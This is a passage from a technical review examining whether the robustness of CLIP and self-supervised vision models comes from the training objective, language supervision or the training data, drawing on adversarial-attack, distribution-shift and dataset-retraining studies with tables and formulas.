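Every comparison of CLIP with supervised training above changes the data along with the protocol. Comparisons between CLIP models show how much the data could matter. Hesse and colleagues list two CLIP ViT-L/14 models, one trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs and one on 2 billion LAION pairs. Relative accuracy under attack is 0.32 for the first and 0.01 for the second, a gap almost four times as large as the average gap between vision-language and supervised models. Under domain change they score 1.04 and 1.07, so CLIP's main advantage holds with both datasets. Tu and colleagues found that a ViT-B/16 trained on a filtered collection of 2 billion pairs averaged 70% over ImageNet and six shifted sets, against 64% for one trained on 2 billion unfiltered LAION pairs.

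The effect of model size is just as hard to separate from that of pre-training data. Vishniakov and colleagues also tested their networks on PUG-ImageNet, a set of computer-generated images with controlled changes of pose, size, texture and other factors. The base-sized supervised ConvNeXt reached 32.2% accuracy and its CLIP counterpart 27.0%. Among the largest versions, CLIP scored higher, with 43.2% against 35.6% for supervised training. But the larger CLIP models had trained on five times as many image-text pairs, while all the supervised models used the same data, so the reversal could come from size, data, or both.

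The output layers also differ. Those of the supervised backbones were trained on exactly the 1,000 classes in the test, and CLIP's zero-shot layers were not. For CLIP's ViT-L/14, Liu and colleagues report a reference accuracy of 68.4%, while Hesse and colleagues report 76%. The most likely cause is different class descriptions, and a difference of this size is enough to change a relative score noticeably. In Vishniakov and colleagues' comparison, CLIP trailed the supervised backbones by 18 points on ImageNet. When they gave all four backbones a newly trained linear layer for each of 19 other data sets, both CLIP versions averaged 72.2%, compared with 71.0% for the supervised ConvNeXt and 67.8% for the supervised ViT.

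## The view that the training objective shapes robustness

Self-supervised training allows a cleaner test of the objective than CLIP does, because a self-supervised network can train on the same ImageNet photographs as a supervised one, without the labels. If the two networks also share an architecture but respond differently to attacks, the loss is the likely cause.

Different training objectives should produce different weaknesses, because the loss determines which images the network learns to give similar features. Cross-entropy rewards a network for giving all golden retrievers the same output, and the network can use any cue that separates them from the other 999 classes, including faint pixel patterns that people cannot see but an attacker can erase or fake. A contrastive loss does not use class labels and rewards the network for telling one golden retriever from another, so the features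 have to preserve small differences between similar images. An attacker may be able to exploit that sensitivity too. It is not obvious from this argument which objective should produce the more robust network.

### Eight networks trained on the same photographs

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, attacked seven self-supervised ResNet-50 checkpoints and PyTorch's standard supervised checkpoint. Each backbone has 23.5 million parameters and was pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Only the supervised network used the labels during pre-training, and the others received a linear classifier afterwards.

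SimCLR and MoCo v3 are contrastive methods, while BYOL and DINO use self-distillation. SwAV clusters images and trains the network to assign two views of an image to the same cluster. Barlow Twins and VICReg train the network to give two views of an image similar outputs while keeping the individual features uncorrelated, so that it cannot give every image the same output.

Çağatan and colleagues used 18 attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image and 16 universal attacks, which add one fixed pattern to every image. The table gives the share of clean accuracy that each network lost, averaged over the attacks. The last column shows results from the same test on nine other classification datasets, with a linear layer trained on the frozen backbone.

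| Network | Clean accuracy | Per-image attacks | Universal attacks | All attacks | Other datasets, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 54% | 36% | 46% | 51% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 56% | 39% | 48% | 55% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 54% | 42% | 48% | 54% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 54% | 43% | 49% | 54% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 61% | 44% | 53% | 57% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 59% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
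| DINO | 75.3% | 64% | 44% | 55% | 57% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 63% | 50% | 57% | 60% |

Five of the seven self-supervised networks lost less than the supervised one on ImageNet, DINO lost the same share, and SwAV lost more. Çağatan and colleagues overstate this result when they describe self-supervised models as consistently more robust. The supervised network did better than SimCLR, SwAV and DINO under per-image attacks, and looks weak mainly because of the universal attacks. The self-supervised networks differ by up to 11 points, while their average is only about 4 points better than the supervised result, which comes from a single checkpoint.

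None of these networks is robust in a strict sense. Forty steps of PGD with a bound of 1/255, a quarter of the common 4/255, reduce every network's accuracy to 1.2% or less, while changing a single pixel lowers each network's accuracy by less than 3 points. The ranking therefore depends on attacks of intermediate strength. Under PGD with a bound of 0.25/255, accuracy is about 43% for MoCo v3, Barlow Twins and VICReg, 40% for BYOL, 35% for the supervised network, and 26% to 27% for SimCLR, SwAV and DINO. The most and least robust groups each contain a contrastive method and a self-distillation method, so these categories do not predict robustness.

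The ranking also changes with the architecture. MoCo v3 was more robust than DINO with a ResNet, but less robust with a ViT. On a ViT of roughly the same size as the ResNet-50, MoCo v3 lost 61% of its accuracy and DINO lost 46%. On the larger ViT-B, MoCo v3 lost 51% and DINO lost 42%.

The differences on ImageNet largely carry over to the nine other datasets, which range from aircraft and cars to food and textures. Networks that lost more on ImageNet usually lost more on the other datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The result again depends on the attack. Under FGSM with a bound of 0.25/255, the supervised network lost the least of all eight networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it lost 53%, while the self-supervised networks lost 58% to 79%. Full fine-tuning considerably narrows the gap between supervised and self-supervised networks.

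Some of this vulnerability may come from the output layer. Çağatan and colleagues measured how much FGSM changes the direction of the class-score vector, relative to how much it changes the direction of the features. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was 3.1 for SwAV, which lost 79% of its accuracy, and 1.5 for SimCLR, which lost 58%. A regression on this ratio and a similar one for the size of the changes accounted for 56% to 85% of the variance in accuracy loss, depending on the dataset. This is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because two unrelated predictors fitted to eight networks would account for 29% on average by chance.

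The training objective made little difference in segmentation, where a network outlines the objects in an image. Çağatan and colleagues attached a segmentation network, DeepLabV3+, to each frozen backbone and measured the average overlap between predicted and true regions. Under attack, the overlap fell by 73% to 78% on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and by 74% to 84% on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The supervised backbone did worst on Pascal VOC and best on Cityscapes.

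Results for object detection were mixed. On INRIA Person, a set of pedestrian photographs, performance fell by 75% to 85%, with the supervised backbone in the middle of that range. COCO was an exception to the general similarity between backbones. Barlow Twins lost 50% of its performance there, and the supervised backbone lost 67%.

Çağatan and colleagues suggest that attacks on segmentation mainly exploit the added segmentation layers, which would explain why the backbone matters so little. But on Pascal VOC, two of the seven attacks were also too strong to reveal a difference, because they reduced the overlap to below 1% for every backbone.

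### Loss, architecture or augmentation?

All three versions of MoCo (momentum contrast) minimise InfoNCE. Version 1 compares each image with a queue of stored features from earlier batches. It computes those features with a second copy of the network, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the main network's weights, like DINO's teacher. Version 2 added a projection head, a small multi-layer network between the backbone and the loss, and stronger augmentation (more drastic random changes to the training images). Version 3 dropped the queue, increased the batch size and added a prediction head, another small network that predicts the features of one view from those of the other.

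| | MoCo v1 | MoCo v2 | MoCo v3, 100 epochs | MoCo v3, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 60.6% | 67.7% | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| Loss under per-image attacks | 66% | 64% | 56% | 54% |
| Loss under universal attacks | 77% | 39% | 40% | 36% |
| Loss under all attacks | 71% | 52% | 48% | 46% |

The 25-point range within this family is more than twice the range across the seven self-supervised methods in the earlier table. Since the contrastive loss is the same throughout, most of the improvement must come from something else in the training procedure.

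The step from version 1 to version 2 helped almost only against universal attacks. Çağatan and colleagues credit the projection head and think augmentation contributed little. This is a guess, because version 2 changed both and they had no checkpoint with only one of the changes.

Version 3 mainly improved resistance to per-image attacks. Longer training explains little of this, because version 3 was already more robust than version 2 when trained for only 100 epochs (passes through the training images), at nearly the same clean accuracy. Çağatan and colleagues point to the prediction head and the larger batches. BYOL, which is also fairly robust, has a prediction head, but Barlow Twins and VICReg are about as robust without one. Çağatan and colleagues also suggest that the slowly averaged second network helps, but this is unlikely to explain the improvement, since all three versions have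 such a network, as does DINO, which lost the most under per-image attacks.

*Augmentations vs Algorithms* (Morningstar, Bijamov and colleagues, 2024) gives a general reason to doubt explanations based on the algorithm. It describes many self-supervised methods within one framework and finds that papers proposing a new algorithm often also introduced new augmentations or a more powerful architecture. It concludes that the diversity of augmentations and the scale of data and models contributed more to recent progress than the algorithms did. Çağatan and colleagues reply that projection and prediction heads had a substantial effect in the MoCo series. Both claims can be true, since Morningstar and colleagues were explaining progress in self-supervised learning generally, not resistance to attacks.

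BYOL is a better test, because some of its published checkpoints differ in augmentation and others in batch size. Çağatan and colleagues found that a BYOL network trained without colour distortion lost 55% of its accuracy under attack, and one trained with only cropping and colour changes lost 54%. With the full set of augmentations, BYOL lost 49% at a batch size of 128, 50% at 512 and 48% in its standard version. Batch size therefore had little effect on BYOL's robustness, which makes it a less likely explanation for MoCo v3 as well.

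The effect of augmentation, which they call modest, is 6 or 7 points, as large as BYOL's advantage over the supervised network. The effect is larger under the intermediate attacks that separate the networks best. Under PGD with a bound of 0.25/255, BYOL scored 26% without colour distortion, 31% with only cropping and colour changes, and 38% with the full set and a batch size of 512. SimCLR, SwAV and DINO also scored about 26%. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the difference between the three BYOL networks, since they kept 41%, 45% and 52% of their clean accuracy under attack.

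Çağatan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not match augmentations across methods, because the necessary checkpoints are not public. The supervised network's small disadvantage could therefore come entirely from differences in augmentation rather than from the labels or the loss, which considerably weakens the case for the objective.

### Contrastive learning and false negatives

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about contrastive methods in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, and proposed a mechanism. A contrastive loss treats every other image in the batch as a negative, including images of the same class, which Gupta and colleagues call false negatives. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so about one negative in ten is false.

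The effect on the features follows from the form of the loss. As the number of negatives $K$ grows, InfoNCE minus the constant $\log K$ approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[s(u,v_0)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{u}\Bigl[\log \mathbb{E}_{v}\, e^{s(u,v)/\tau}\Bigr].$$

The first term of the contrastive loss pulls the two views of an image together. The second pushes all images apart and is lowest when their features, scaled to length 1, spread evenly over a sphere. Each class then covers a wide area close to neighbouring classes, so a small perturbation can move an image across the boundary. With labels, the loss can treat images of the same class as matching pairs, so that each class forms a tight cluster and only the classes spread out.

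To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs each and averaged the results over five runs. They used the same augmentations throughout, except for weaker colour changes under cross-entropy. They also tried a version of contrastive training that leaves out suspected false negatives, which are images whose features are very similar to those of the image being compared. The similarity threshold starts high and falls during training, because early features are unreliable.

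| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 29.6% | 18.6% |
| Supervised, contrastive | 95.5% | 38.8% | 24.3% |
| Self-supervised, contrastive | 92.7% | 26.8% | 13.7% |
| Self-supervised, contrastive, suspected false negatives removed | 93.5% | 33.6% | 19.3% |

This is stronger evidence for the objective than any comparison of published checkpoints, because the two plain contrastive networks have the same architecture, images, augmentations and training length but differ in whether the loss uses labels. On average, images of different classes were 1.98 times as far apart as images of the same class in the supervised network, and 1.19 times as far apart in the self-supervised one. Removing suspected false negatives closed 58% of the gap in relative accuracy under AutoAttack, and 68% under FGSM with a bound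 of 16/255. Two earlier methods for removing false negatives gave higher clean accuracy, about 95%, but smaller gains under attack, so higher clean accuracy alone does not explain the improvement.

The results on CIFAR-100 fit the cluster explanation less well. The self-supervised network was again the least robust, with 8.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the supervised contrastive network scored 11.9%, below the 13.6% of the network trained with cross-entropy. Tighter clusters should have given the contrastive network the advantage, as they did on CIFAR-10.

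Several of Çağatan and colleagues' results contradict the mechanism as a general explanation. MoCo v3 uses negatives and was the most robust of their ResNets, while DINO uses none and lost the most under per-image attacks. They also measured distances within and between classes on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful correlation with robustness.

The two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Under FGSM with a bound of 0.25/255, both report an ImageNet accuracy of 24% for SimCLR and 39% for BYOL, and 38% or 39% for the supervised ResNet. But Gupta and colleagues tested MoCo v3 only as a ViT, the architecture in which it is fragile. It lost 64% of its accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42% for a supervised ViT and 34% for DINO. They also did not test universal attacks, under which the supervised ResNet does worst relative to the self-supervised ones.

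The number of classes may also matter. On ImageNet, only about one negative in a thousand belongs to the same class as the image it is compared with, so false negatives should do less harm there than on CIFAR-10. However, many ImageNet classes, such as related dog breeds, look alike. Most plausibly, false negatives can make a network more fragile, but other parts of the training procedure can outweigh their effect.

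### Corruptions and changes of style

Gupta and colleagues also compared ResNet-50s on ImageNet-C. On average, SimCLR's drop in accuracy was 33% larger than the supervised network's and SwAV's was 12% larger, while BYOL did about as well as the supervised network. SimCLR did comparatively well under changes in brightness and contrast, which are among the alterations used in its training.

A later benchmark gives self-supervised training a better result. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes under 14 shifts. Eight are styles, such as cartoon, tattoo or plush toy, and six are conditions such as snow, fog or dust. Small add-ons to the generator control the strength of each shift, so that the same scene can go from clear to heavy snow in steps. The main score compares the increase in a model's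 error with that of AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{rCE} = \frac{\sum_s (E_s - E_0)}{\sum_s (E^{\mathrm{Alex}}_s - E^{\mathrm{Alex}}_0)},$$

where $E_s$ is the error at strength $s$ and $E_0$ the error without the shift. The result is an average over all shifts, and lower is better. Dünkel and colleagues compared five ways of pre-training a ViT-B/16. The table adds DeiT-3, a more modern supervised training recipe for the same architecture, which they tested in a separate comparison.

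| Pre-training of the ViT-B/16 | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 0.926 |
| MAE, ImageNet-1k | 0.732 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 0.722 |
| MoCo v3, ImageNet-1k | 0.669 |
| DINO, ImageNet-1k | 0.636 |
| Supervised with the DeiT-3 recipe, ImageNet-1k | 0.610 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pre-training improves robustness more than additional labelled data does. This holds for DINO and MoCo v3 but not for MAE, which scores slightly worse than supervised training on ImageNet-21k. DeiT-3 is a more serious problem for the conclusion because it uses labels and only ImageNet-1k, yet beats all three self-supervised networks. The choice of supervised recipe therefore matters more than the choice between supervised and self-supervised training.

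The self-supervised networks in this comparison had also been fine-tuned on labelled ImageNet images. When Dünkel and colleagues tested a frozen DINO backbone with only a linear layer on top, its accuracy fell from 90% on unshifted images to 71% at the strongest shift. The older supervised ViT had almost the same drop, from 87% to 69%. DINO's clear advantage in the table therefore depends on fine-tuning. The benchmark may also favour DINO slightly, because the filter that removes failed images relies partly on features from DINOv2, DINO's successor.

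All these comparisons change more than the loss. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that changes nothing else. It follows the MoCo v3 recipe for ViTs but replaces InfoNCE with a new loss called gSAP. InfoNCE compares a matching pair only with other pairs that involve the same image. gSAP ranks all pairs in the batch in a single list by similarity, and rewards the network for placing matching pairs at the top:

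$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gSAP}} = 1 - \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \frac{\sum_{j \in P} \sigma\bigl((s_j - s_i)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{j \in \Omega} \sigma\bigl((s_j - s_i)/\tau\bigr)}.$$

Here $P$ is the set of matching pairs, $\Omega$ the set of all pairs, and $s_i$ the similarity of pair $i$. The fraction is approximately the share of matching pairs among all pairs ranked at least as high as $i$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ replaces a yes-or-no comparison, which would have no useful gradient. The table shows accuracy with a linear layer trained on ImageNet.

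| Test set | ViT-S, InfoNCE | ViT-S, gSAP | ViT-B, InfoNCE | ViT-B, gSAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.2% | 73.5% | 76.7% | 75.6% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.1% | 61.9% | 65.2% | 63.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 32.0% | 34.3% | 35.9% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 21.3% | 23.1% | 24.9% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet-C | 44.6% | 46.3% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

For the small ViT-S, the new loss raised accuracy on renditions, sketches and corrupted images by about 2 points but barely changed it on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The loss alone can therefore affect robustness. For the larger ViT-B, both losses gave the same average accuracy over the three shifted sets, and accuracy on corrupted images differed by at most 0.1 points.

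The gains were larger with a classifier that has no trained layer and instead looks up the 20 most similar training images. With this classifier, gSAP improved accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.3 points for ViT-S and 1.6 points for ViT-B. A linear layer can apparently make up for some of the differences between the two sets of features.

Changing the loss from InfoNCE to gSAP left the ViT-B's accuracy on corrupted images almost unchanged but greatly improved its features for fine distinctions. On Stanford Cars, where the task is to tell car models apart, a linear layer on the ViT-B scored 49.9% after training with InfoNCE and 64.3% after training with gSAP. Both losses are contrastive, however, and the experiment did not include adversarial attacks, so a switch between supervised and self-supervised training could still have a larger effect on robustness.

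## The view that training data matter more than language supervision

Models trained on ImageNet typically lose about 12 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. Before CLIP appeared in 2021, years of research on robust training had produced no method that reduced this loss. CLIP models lost only about 6 points, and they also did better than expected on ObjectNet, renditions and sketches. Training on captions seemed a likely explanation, because captions contain more detail than class labels.

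But captions were only one of several changes. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) listed five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the distribution of its images, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the contrastive loss. They left out architecture and model size because Radford and colleagues had found that neither affected the robustness of CLIP models. They measured effective robustness, with ImageNet as the reference set.

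The size of the training set was the easiest explanation to rule out. More data of the same kind only moves a model along the line, so the size of CLIP's training set can explain its accuracy but not why it lies above the line for ImageNet models.

### The same photographs with captions and with labels

To test language supervision, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they used the image addresses in an old ImageNet release to recover the text posted with the photographs. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, contains 463,622 ImageNet training photographs, each with whatever title, description and tags its owner had written. For 94% of them, this text includes the name of the ImageNet class.

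They then trained one ResNet-50 with CLIP's loss on the captions and another with cross-entropy on the class labels. The classifier was much more accurate, so the fair comparison is with classifiers trained on only part of the data, whose ImageNet accuracy is close to CLIP's.

| Test set | CLIP, all images | Classifier, 30% of images | Classifier, 40% of images | Classifier, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
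| ImageNet | 31.5% | 29.3% | 33.8% | 48.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 24.0% | 23.1% | 27.6% | 40.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 10.9% | 10.8% | 13.0% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 10.8% |
| ObjectNet | 9.1% | 6.0% | 7.9% | 15.8% |

Interpolating between the two smaller classifiers gives an estimate of how accurate a classifier that scores 31.5% on ImageNet would be on each of the other test sets. CLIP scores 1.0 to 1.4 points below this estimate on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and 2.2 points above it on ObjectNet. Training with captions on the same photographs therefore did not improve robustness in general.

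One objection is that half a million captions are too few to learn much language from, since OpenAI's CLIP had more than 800 times as many. Fang and colleagues addressed this by using OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million pairs, and keeping its weights fixed. The image encoder became more accurate but not more robust. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but its accuracy on each of the four shifted sets stayed within 2 points of the accuracy predicted from the classifiers' results.

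Most of what photographers write also does little to help a model recognise ImageNet's classes. When Fang and colleagues replaced each caption with template sentences containing the class name, CLIP's accuracy rose to 50.5%, slightly above the classifier's.

The experiment rules out the idea that captions make a network robust regardless of which images they accompany. Captions might still help when the images are more varied than ImageNet's. Testing that requires a data set on which CLIP training does produce high effective robustness.

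### Matching CLIP without a text encoder

YFCC-15M is such a data set. It contains 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. Fang and colleagues used it to build a classifier with almost no language processing, in two stages:

1. They took a ViT-B/16 that other researchers had pre-trained with SimCLR on the YFCC-15M images alone.
2. They searched the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes, kept each image whose text matched exactly one class, and fine-tuned the network on these images with cross-entropy.

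The search yielded labels for 1.7 million images, or 11.4% of the collection, in 953 of the 1,000 classes. The number of images in each of these classes ranged from one to 280,351.

| Training on YFCC-15M, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then labels from text matches | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both networks keep about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy under distribution shift and have similar effective robustness. CLIP's robustness on these images therefore does not require a text encoder or a loss that compares images with sentences.

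The pipeline still used language, because the labels came from the captions, but the captions contributed little to the features. Networks trained only on the matched labels, without SimCLR pre-training, reached at most 5.7% accuracy on ImageNet. With SimCLR pre-training, one pass through the labelled images was enough, and further passes lowered accuracy, probably because many of the labels were wrong.

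Fang and colleagues tested the effect of language at test time by changing the class descriptions of a trained CLIP model in over a hundred ways. They varied the templates, added synonyms and surrounded the class names with random words. Some versions raised effective robustness, but only because they made the model much less accurate. Random guessing has the same effect. Suppose a model on the baseline scores 75% on the reference set and 63% under shift. If it guessed at random on half of the images, it would score 37.6% and 31.6%. A logit line with a slope of 1 predicts only 25.4% under shift at 37.6% reference accuracy, so guessing would add about 6 points of effective robustness.

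The last possible explanation for CLIP's robustness was its contrastive loss. SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which all learn by comparing views of images, showed little or no effective robustness after pre-training on ImageNet. MAE did better but was still far less robust than CLIP, and Fang and colleagues could not explain why.

The remaining explanation was the distribution of the images. Models trained on YFCC had higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet, with or without a text encoder. Fang and colleagues conclude that captions help only indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied images that have no class labels. They do not identify which property of those images matters. Their result is also based on a single reference set, ImageNet.

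### Which reference set?

A network trained on ImageNet has an advantage on the ImageNet test set over one trained on YFCC. Its ImageNet accuracy is high relative to its general skill, so the baseline predicts high accuracy under shift. Shi and colleagues tested whether this could make networks trained on YFCC appear robust. They built a second reference set from YFCC images, labelled by matching captions with class names, and plotted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 against accuracy on each reference set.

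With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC models lay above the ImageNet models over almost the whole range, as Fang and colleagues had found, but the order was mostly reversed with YFCC as the reference. Each group looked more robust when the reference set came from the other group's training data, so neither plot alone can show which group is more robust.

Shi and colleagues therefore predict accuracy under shift from both reference accuracies at once:

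$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{expit}\bigl(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\bigr),$$

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_1(f), \mathrm{acc}_2(f)\bigr).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are the accuracies on the two reference sets, and linear regression gives $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line. Shi and colleagues fitted it by training networks on ImageNet, on the web data, on parts of each, and on mixtures of the two. The mixtures give combinations of the two accuracies that neither data set would produce alone.

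The table gives the average effective robustness over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, in percentage points. LAION here means a subset of 15 million pairs, except in the last row, where the models come from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP.

| CLIP models | ImageNet as only reference | Two references |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| Trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
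| Downloaded from OpenCLIP, YFCC | 5.98 | 1.26 |
| Downloaded from OpenCLIP, LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 |

The plane's fit included the models in the first two rows, which partly explains their small values. It did not include the downloaded models, so they are a stricter test. They also lose most of their advantage on average, but the results vary by test set. The downloaded LAION models still exceed the prediction by 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, down from 39.8, and fall 1.3 points short of it on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

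Adding the second reference also makes the predictions much more accurate. For the ImageNet and LAION models together, ImageNet accuracy alone explains 22% of the variance in ImageNet-R accuracy, and the two reference accuracies together explain 98%. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no real advantage in effective robustness over standard classifiers.

This conclusion is compatible with CLIP being much more accurate on sketches, since effective robustness measures only the accuracy that the reference sets do not predict. What the result means also depends on the reference sets. If a reference set drawn from LAION contains drawings and paintings, as LAION does, a model's score on it already partly reflects its skill with drawings. An effective robustness of zero could then mean that CLIP does well on sketches because it trained on sketches.

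The method also requires a test set that matches each model's training data, so it cannot be used directly on models with private data, such as OpenAI's original CLIP. Shi and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about SLIP, which combines CLIP's loss with SimCLR's. SLIP models trained on YFCC kept an average advantage of 3.2 points with two references, but SimCLR's altered images may effectively change the training distribution.

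### Sketches in the training data

Sketches and paintings are out-of-support for a network trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs, but they may be ordinary for a network trained on images from the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on sketches without a similar image in LAION and up to 69% on sketches with a duplicate there.

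Duplicates might simply be easy images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the suspicious images and trained CLIP again. They measured the similarity $s$ of two images by the cosine similarity of their features in an existing CLIP model. From a deduplicated LAION set of 200 million images, to which they had added ImageNet, they removed every image $x$ for which

$$s(t, x) > \max_{z \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t, z)$$

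for at least one test image $t$. After this pruning, the most similar training image to any test sketch was no more similar than the closest one in ImageNet.

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the collection, and lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. The trend for models trained on ImageNet predicts only about 14% for a network with the same ImageNet accuracy, so CLIP kept an advantage of about 30 points. Pruning for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy on renditions from 72.9% to 69.5%. Near-copies of the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's success.

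But the pruning works image by image, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge. It removes a training sketch of a dog that resembles a test sketch of a dog but leaves sketches of other animals and objects, so the network could still learn what sketches look like in general.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style instead. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based mainly on whether the image preserved fine texture, and used most of them to train classifiers that sort images by style. With the classifiers set to 98% precision, they found that at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION images were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the set that the 2023 study had pruned for all six of its test sets.

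The classifiers yielded 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on the natural images and compared it with networks trained on other sets of 57 million images. The test sets include ImageNet's variants and DomainNet, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches. Several test sets contained images of the wrong style, so the table uses cleaned versions.

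| 57 million training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not lower accuracy on natural images. The ratio between the accuracy of the natural-only network and that of one trained on a random sample barely changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs would probably not have closed the gap. This is strong evidence that most of CLIP's success with sketches and paintings comes from training on sketches and paintings. The 30 points that remained after pruning in the 2023 result could therefore come largely from the renditions still in the training data.

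Photographs do help somewhat, since networks trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Networks are also limited in how freely they can combine what they have learned. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, a 2025 follow-up with specially constructed training sets, reports that a network needs a variety of styles in its training data to succeed on a new style or a new combination, such as sketches of a class it has seen only in photographs. Some of these combinations were harder than an entirely new style.

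Renditions do not explain CLIP's results on ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2, which consist of photographs. On these datasets, the network trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as networks trained on LAION as a whole, and more than ImageNet models. The greater variety of web photographs is a plausible cause of this advantage. But the comparison uses ImageNet as its only reference set, so the advantage may shrink or disappear under the test Shi and colleagues propose.

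### CLIP and DINO trained on the same images

All the networks in the retraining experiments learned from captions, so the results show what the data contribute to CLIP but not what language contributes. Hesse and colleagues infer that the language part of vision-language models probably matters in addition to the size of the data. When they ranked their checkpoints by raw accuracy under domain change, 14 of the top 15 were vision-language models, led by a SigLIP 2 model with 87%. The exception was a DINOv2 ViT-L/14 with a trained linear layer, which scored 79%.

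The ranking is weak evidence for this, because the models differ in much more than language. DINOv2 trained on about a third as many images as even the MetaCLIP models on the list, which had 400 million pairs. The training sets may also contain different shares of sketches and paintings, which the retraining experiments show to be decisive for this kind of test. Only DINOv2's output layer had trained on ImageNet. DINOv2 also slightly outscored the smaller MetaCLIP ViT-B/16, which reached 78%, so model size matters too.

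In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained CLIP and DINO from scratch on the same 10 million images from DataComp, a public collection of web images with captions. Both networks were ViT-B/16s, trained for 20 epochs with the same optimiser and learning rate. Only CLIP received the captions. The table gives the accuracy of linear layers trained on the frozen features.

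| Test set | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 82.8% | 86.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| CUB (bird species) | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flowers | 78.7% | 80.7% |

CLIP lost 12.8 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and DINO lost 12.9. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the CIFAR-10 classes, CLIP lost 7.9 points and DINO 6.1. Training on captions therefore did not protect CLIP against these two mild shifts, which agrees with Fang and colleagues.

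Captions did help models tell similar things apart. CLIP was 20.6 points better on car models and 9.3 points better on bird species, though slightly worse on flowers. Language may not be the only way to get this benefit, since the gSAP loss also brought a large gain on the car data without text.

To see what else had changed, Liu and colleagues looked for pairs of images that one network treated as similar and the other as different. CLIP tended to group images by the type of object or by the words visible in them, and DINO by colour and visual style. Between images of different letters and digits, they measured an average cosine similarity of 0.71 for CLIP and 0.88 for DINO, so CLIP separated the characters more clearly. For images of simple patterns such as grids and dots, DINO's average was slightly lower, at 0.48 compared with 0.50 for CLIP.

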